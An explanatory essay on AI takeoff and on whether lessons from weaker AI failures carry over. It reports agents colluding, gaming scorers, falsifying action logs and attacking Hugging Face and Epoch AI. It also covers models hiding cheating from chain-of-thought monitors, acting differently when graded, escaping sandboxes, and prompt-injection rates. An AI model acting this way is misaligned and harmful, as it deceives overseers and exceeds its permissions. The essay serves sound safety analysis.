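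How long a country can slow down alone also depends on its competitors. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. So two years is longer than the American lead on either estimate. ChinaTalk argues slowing down would shrink the lead less than people expect, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American advances to copy. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate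 one. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Many people who disagree about slowing AI development now still want the ability to slow it later. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, aren't sure that AI-driven research will prove dangerous enough to justify slowing it, but recommend preparing in ways that would do little harm if it doesn't. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists such preparations, including better ways for rival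 countries to verify that each is keeping an agreement. Without them, they say, their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible. Erdil estimates about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which may not be enough to justify a pause now but seems easily enough to justify this kind of preparation.

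## Whether failures of weaker systems teach about stronger ones

People can use the time before far more capable AI arrives to study how current models fail. That time is much less useful if the lessons don't apply to the more capable systems.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify the premises behind what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with people finding countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure, unlike a failure of computer security, leaves no second chance.

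### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that AI will at some point gain many new abilities at once, while its alignment fails to keep up. He called this the "sharp left turn" and compared it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and for a long time their desires for food and sex led them to do so. Then human abilities spread to farming, medicine and rockets, but human desires didn't become any better aimed at leaving descendants, and people invented contraception.

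On this argument, capabilities spread further than alignment because acting on mistaken beliefs leads to failures that help correct them. An engineer who gets the physics wrong builds a rocket that explodes, so an AI that learns to reason well in one area has learned something that also works in others. Acting on mistaken goals doesn't correct them in the same way. An alignment method might therefore seem to work on a weak system only because the system can't yet do much to pursue goals that differ from its developers'.

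Quintin Pope objects to the evolutionary analogy because AI developers don't lose what each generation has learned, and his objection applies here too. But the point about feedback doesn't depend on evolution, and researchers can partly test it by measuring how far good or bad behaviour spreads beyond the situations where a model learned it.

The results so far are mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model became immoral in general, for example suggesting that a bored user try taking random expired medicines. Some people, including Yudkowsky, thought this might be very good news, because if a little bad training spreads that widely, a little good training might too.

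In August 2026 Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. "Hacker Opus", as the researchers called it, cheated readily on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example. But the researchers could get it to do what it had refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

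Neither experiment involved a leap in capability, so neither tests Soares's full claim. The second experiment is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the effects of good training will generalise by themselves, since good behaviour might also depend on whether the model thinks it is being graded.

*takes on takeoff*, an essay that gives the loss of transfer as the main reason to care about jumps, describes three ways a jump could happen:

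- Somebody discovers a new technique that nobody had made work before.
- A different kind of thinking, which didn't work in smaller models, starts to work in larger ones.
- The same kind of thinking passes a threshold and produces very different behaviour.

The third is the least worrying for transfer, because the inside of the model hasn't changed much and researchers may find something stable to rely on. The second is harder to deal with, because although many people might expect a technique to work eventually, they couldn't study its faults until it did.

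### One attempt, even on a smooth curve

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can test alignment methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on AI that could. Developers can fix a method that fails on a weak system, but they may not get another try if it fails on a system that can take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, because engineers can test every part on the ground but can't go and repair the probe after launch.

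This argument applies even if AI progress is gradual. Suppose AI improves by the same small amount every month. There will still be a first month in which some AI could take over if it tried, and no earlier test will have shown how AI behaves in that position. The previous month's model may be almost as capable, but an attempt by that model would fail, so even if it wanted power, it would have a reason to behave well.

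Smooth progress makes it more likely that people see a failed takeover attempt before a successful one, if weak systems try despite poor odds. For example, suppose four successive models would have a 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% chance of taking over if they tried. If each tries once, there is an 86% chance that the first three all fail, giving people three warnings. If the models instead wait until they have a reasonable chance, the first attempt anyone sees is the one with a 30% chance of success.

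Many space probes have worked on the first try because their engineers understood the conditions well enough to predict what would happen, so the first-try argument doesn't show that alignment methods will fail. Its strength depends mostly on how well people understand AI, and at present they understand it much less well than engineers understand a probe. Researchers can also test models by staging fake opportunities to seize power, but these tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

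### Each generation as a test of the next

The case for transfer relies on earlier findings that have lasted. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU, argued in a 2022 essay that findings about AI often hold for much larger and quite different systems, even though new abilities keep appearing unexpectedly. For example, researchers found around 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and others later found similar weaknesses in many other kinds of model. Steinhardt added that it takes thought to work out which version of a finding will carry over and what might stop it.

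AI systems still have a related weakness. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document, and an AI that reads it may follow them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security startup Gray Swan compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model it tested, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. For the most vulnerable, a model from Nvidia, the figure was 94.3%. Someone who in 2013 had studied how image classifiers could be fooled would have been right to expect this kind of trouble, but couldn't have predicted the details.

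If progress is continuous, a finding only has to hold from one generation of models to the next, since researchers can recheck it on each new model. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on this. Anthropic reasoned similarly in its *2025 pilot risk report*, which used Claude Opus 4's continuity with earlier models as evidence that the model wasn't capable of scheming and wasn't hiding its reasoning in a code.

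An earlier model's behavior is reasonable evidence about the next model when the two are similar and people understood the earlier one well. But checks can find only faults that show up. If a fault stays hidden in one generation, the similarity between generations gives people a reason to trust the next one too.

### Problems that training hides

Companies have good reasons to fix the problems they can see, and they usually judge a fix by whether the problem stops appearing. A model that has learned to cheat without anyone noticing passes this test just as well as one that has stopped cheating. After many rounds of fixes, the remaining problems might mostly be ones that nobody can see. In that case, a slow takeoff would make the danger less obvious than Shlegeris expected.

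*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This could be far more effective than watching only the stronger model's actions and answers. Small amounts of training that penalised the model when the monitor caught it also helped, but under enough pressure models learned to hide their intentions, as Zvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

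About a year and a half later, Google reported something similar. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally affected by what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage from Google quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

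We can combine these figures if we assume that the signs of cheating rose in proportion to cheating. For every 100 times the model cheated at the start, it cheated 126 times at the end. It did not mention the cheating in 11 of the first 100 cases and 46 of the later 126, so silent cheating roughly quadrupled. Openly discussed cheating fell only from 89 cases to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

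In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention it less in the run where it did. But that was one small run, and even at the end of it the model openly discussed almost two-thirds of its cheating, so a careful reader of its reasoning would still have caught most of it. Training can hide a problem, as the concealment argument holds, but here it hid only part of the cheating.

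A model might also behave well for a reason that won't last. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that try to please the grader, the automated process that scores their work. Such a model behaves just like an aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, and another copy on invented documents saying that it rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

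They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, from earlier and later in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if taught that it rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it expected honesty to be rewarded, but far less honest when it didn't. An ordinary honesty test, in which the model expects the grader to reward honesty, would therefore have shown improvement. This supports part of Soares's argument, since capabilities training made the model prioritize its score over what its developers wanted. But the change was gradual, and the right test could already detect a small effect in the earlier version.

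Released models also go through safety training, which might reduce the effect, but might also just teach them more about what graders like. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Argon's reasoning during one test, where it decided against a deceptive act because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but it's hard to know what Argon would do if it didn't expect to be written about.

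### The Hugging Face incident

The main warning shot so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

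OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they began to work together on fooling the program that scored them. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% joined in.

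The investigators found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Early reports had said they wanted to steal the answers. Their written reasoning showed they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they went ahead because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their "peers". At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators checked had small false entries. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

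Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, according to the summary by Christiano and Wiblin. The two main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The investigation supports the first difference, since the agents hardly seemed to think about human readers and made no effort to disguise their reasoning.

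These are large omissions, but the incident is still worrying because the agents organised themselves, divided up the work and kept going for days, though nobody had trained them to do this together. And although they showed no hostility, models that are better at noticing that humans might stop them could behave differently.

The attack may have happened only because OpenAI accidentally set impossible tasks, which would make it less alarming, but people will go on making that mistake. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents impossible tasks and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 of them probed Epoch AI's website for confidential data. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Trajectory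 Labs said the agents were running on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

Google DeepMind had also seen a smaller version of this with an older model. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes 100 agents that shared a library of findings while working on 71 mathematics problems. The researchers had told them not to cheat. After an hour, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all the remaining problems. Of the agents, 62% never noticed the flaw, 14% used it, and 24% refused to use it, with some reporting the others.

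In Google DeepMind's experiment, nearly two-thirds of the agents that knew about the flaw refused to use it, whereas at OpenAI almost every agent on the message board joined the attack. The models, tasks and instructions all differed, so we can't attribute the gap to capability. But someone who had seen only Google DeepMind's experiment could have predicted that a cheat would spread through a group of agents, and would have badly underestimated how many would take part.

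OpenAI's response focused on containing and supervising its agents. In *AI #178*, Zvi says the company wanted to present the incident as largely a problem of infrastructure and safeguards, and agrees that OpenAI needs more secure test environments and better supervision. But Zvi thinks the real problem is that training produces models determined to complete tasks by means their users would never accept. OpenAI seems to have gone further with at least one later system. According to a headline from Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*, OpenAI cancelled its next model because it couldn't trust the model to follow the rules.

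Other companies also fixed the test environment. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all escaped through the same flaws in one testing firm's systems, which the firm has since repaired. These repairs were necessary, but they don't make the models less inclined to escape. If companies stop there, the next visible failure will come from a model capable enough to get around the better defences.

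In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The concealment argument gives one reason to take this seriously, since these agents left a detailed written record of what they were trying to do and later models may not.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

If developers are learning from failures like these, newer models should cheat less. Gray Swan's tracker, published in December, measures how often agents in 25 scenarios exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each did 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the other end, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

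The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face five months earlier had the lowest rate. This suggests developers can greatly reduce cheating of a known kind when they try. But iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, so not every model in use reflects the lesson these two companies have applied.

Even at the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities, if the opportunities are independent. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants the rate to be very close to zero because agents encounter such opportunities many times a day.

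The ranking also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, and best, score on CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in the autumn. It scored 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest was Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, so any OpenAI model in the comparison must have scored at least that high. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later and may really be better, but it may also have learned the kinds of situation that Gray Swan's test covers.

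Højmark and colleagues' work also suggests caution, because a model that tries to please graders should do well on a cheating test if it recognises the test. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked out that the researchers were testing whether it would side with the grader or the user, and sided with the user. Low cheating rates are good news for people who use these models for ordinary work, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model would act when nobody is checking.

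### Which lessons are likely to carry over

Lessons about training incentives are the most likely to apply to stronger systems. If a developer rewards a model for passing an automatic check, the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task. Models from several companies, with very different abilities, have now done this, and the explanation doesn't depend on the model being weak. People also predicted some of this behavior. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that AI safety researchers had long discussed models learning to evade monitors, but that the problem was mainly theoretical until recently.

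The remedies are less certain to last than the diagnosis. For example, developers can tell a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to disobey. Højmark and colleagues say this helps but can still have unwanted effects elsewhere. Better checks also help, but a more capable model will find flaws in them that its developers missed.

Lessons about detection are the most likely to stop applying. In 2025 a weak model could usefully monitor a stronger one by reading its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that by September 2026 this worked substantially less well on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, because Astra could do more without writing its reasoning down and had more control over what it wrote. OpenAI says it had put no direct pressure on the reasoning and that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.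 Pachocki, its chief scientist, describes the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

Developers can also lose a method of detection without noticing. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it didn't exist yet. TNW (2026) reports that about 40 researchers from the main AI companies and elsewhere had asked in July 2025 for standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. They wanted developers to publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

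There may be ways to keep detection working for longer. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin, two researchers at Scale, describe training models to admit when a hint in the question has influenced their answer. The trained models still learned to cheat, but they almost always said so. Argon can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, but Zvi notes that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Reading models' reasoning will remain useful for as long as they need to write it out to do difficult and dangerous work, though nobody knows how long that will be.

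Lessons about institutions don't depend much on how a particular model works. Recording failures, investigating their causes and letting outsiders check the results will be useful whatever AI looks like in five years. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to do this for the most serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers running the investigations. The Hugging Face investigation showed the value of this by correcting the early account of the agents' goals.

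But developers also have to apply what they learn from weaker systems. OpenAI published its warning about penalising a model's reasoning in March 2025. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic later exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such accident at the company, and Google's run was an accident too. The finding still applied to newer models, but developers who knew about it made the mistake anyway.

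Some of the new safeguards are voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an agreement with the White House to strengthen their internal controls and monitoring. METR has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, which gives outsiders some evidence about detection. But the Hugging Face investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so it leaves open whether the company also changed the training that made its agents try so hard to pass.
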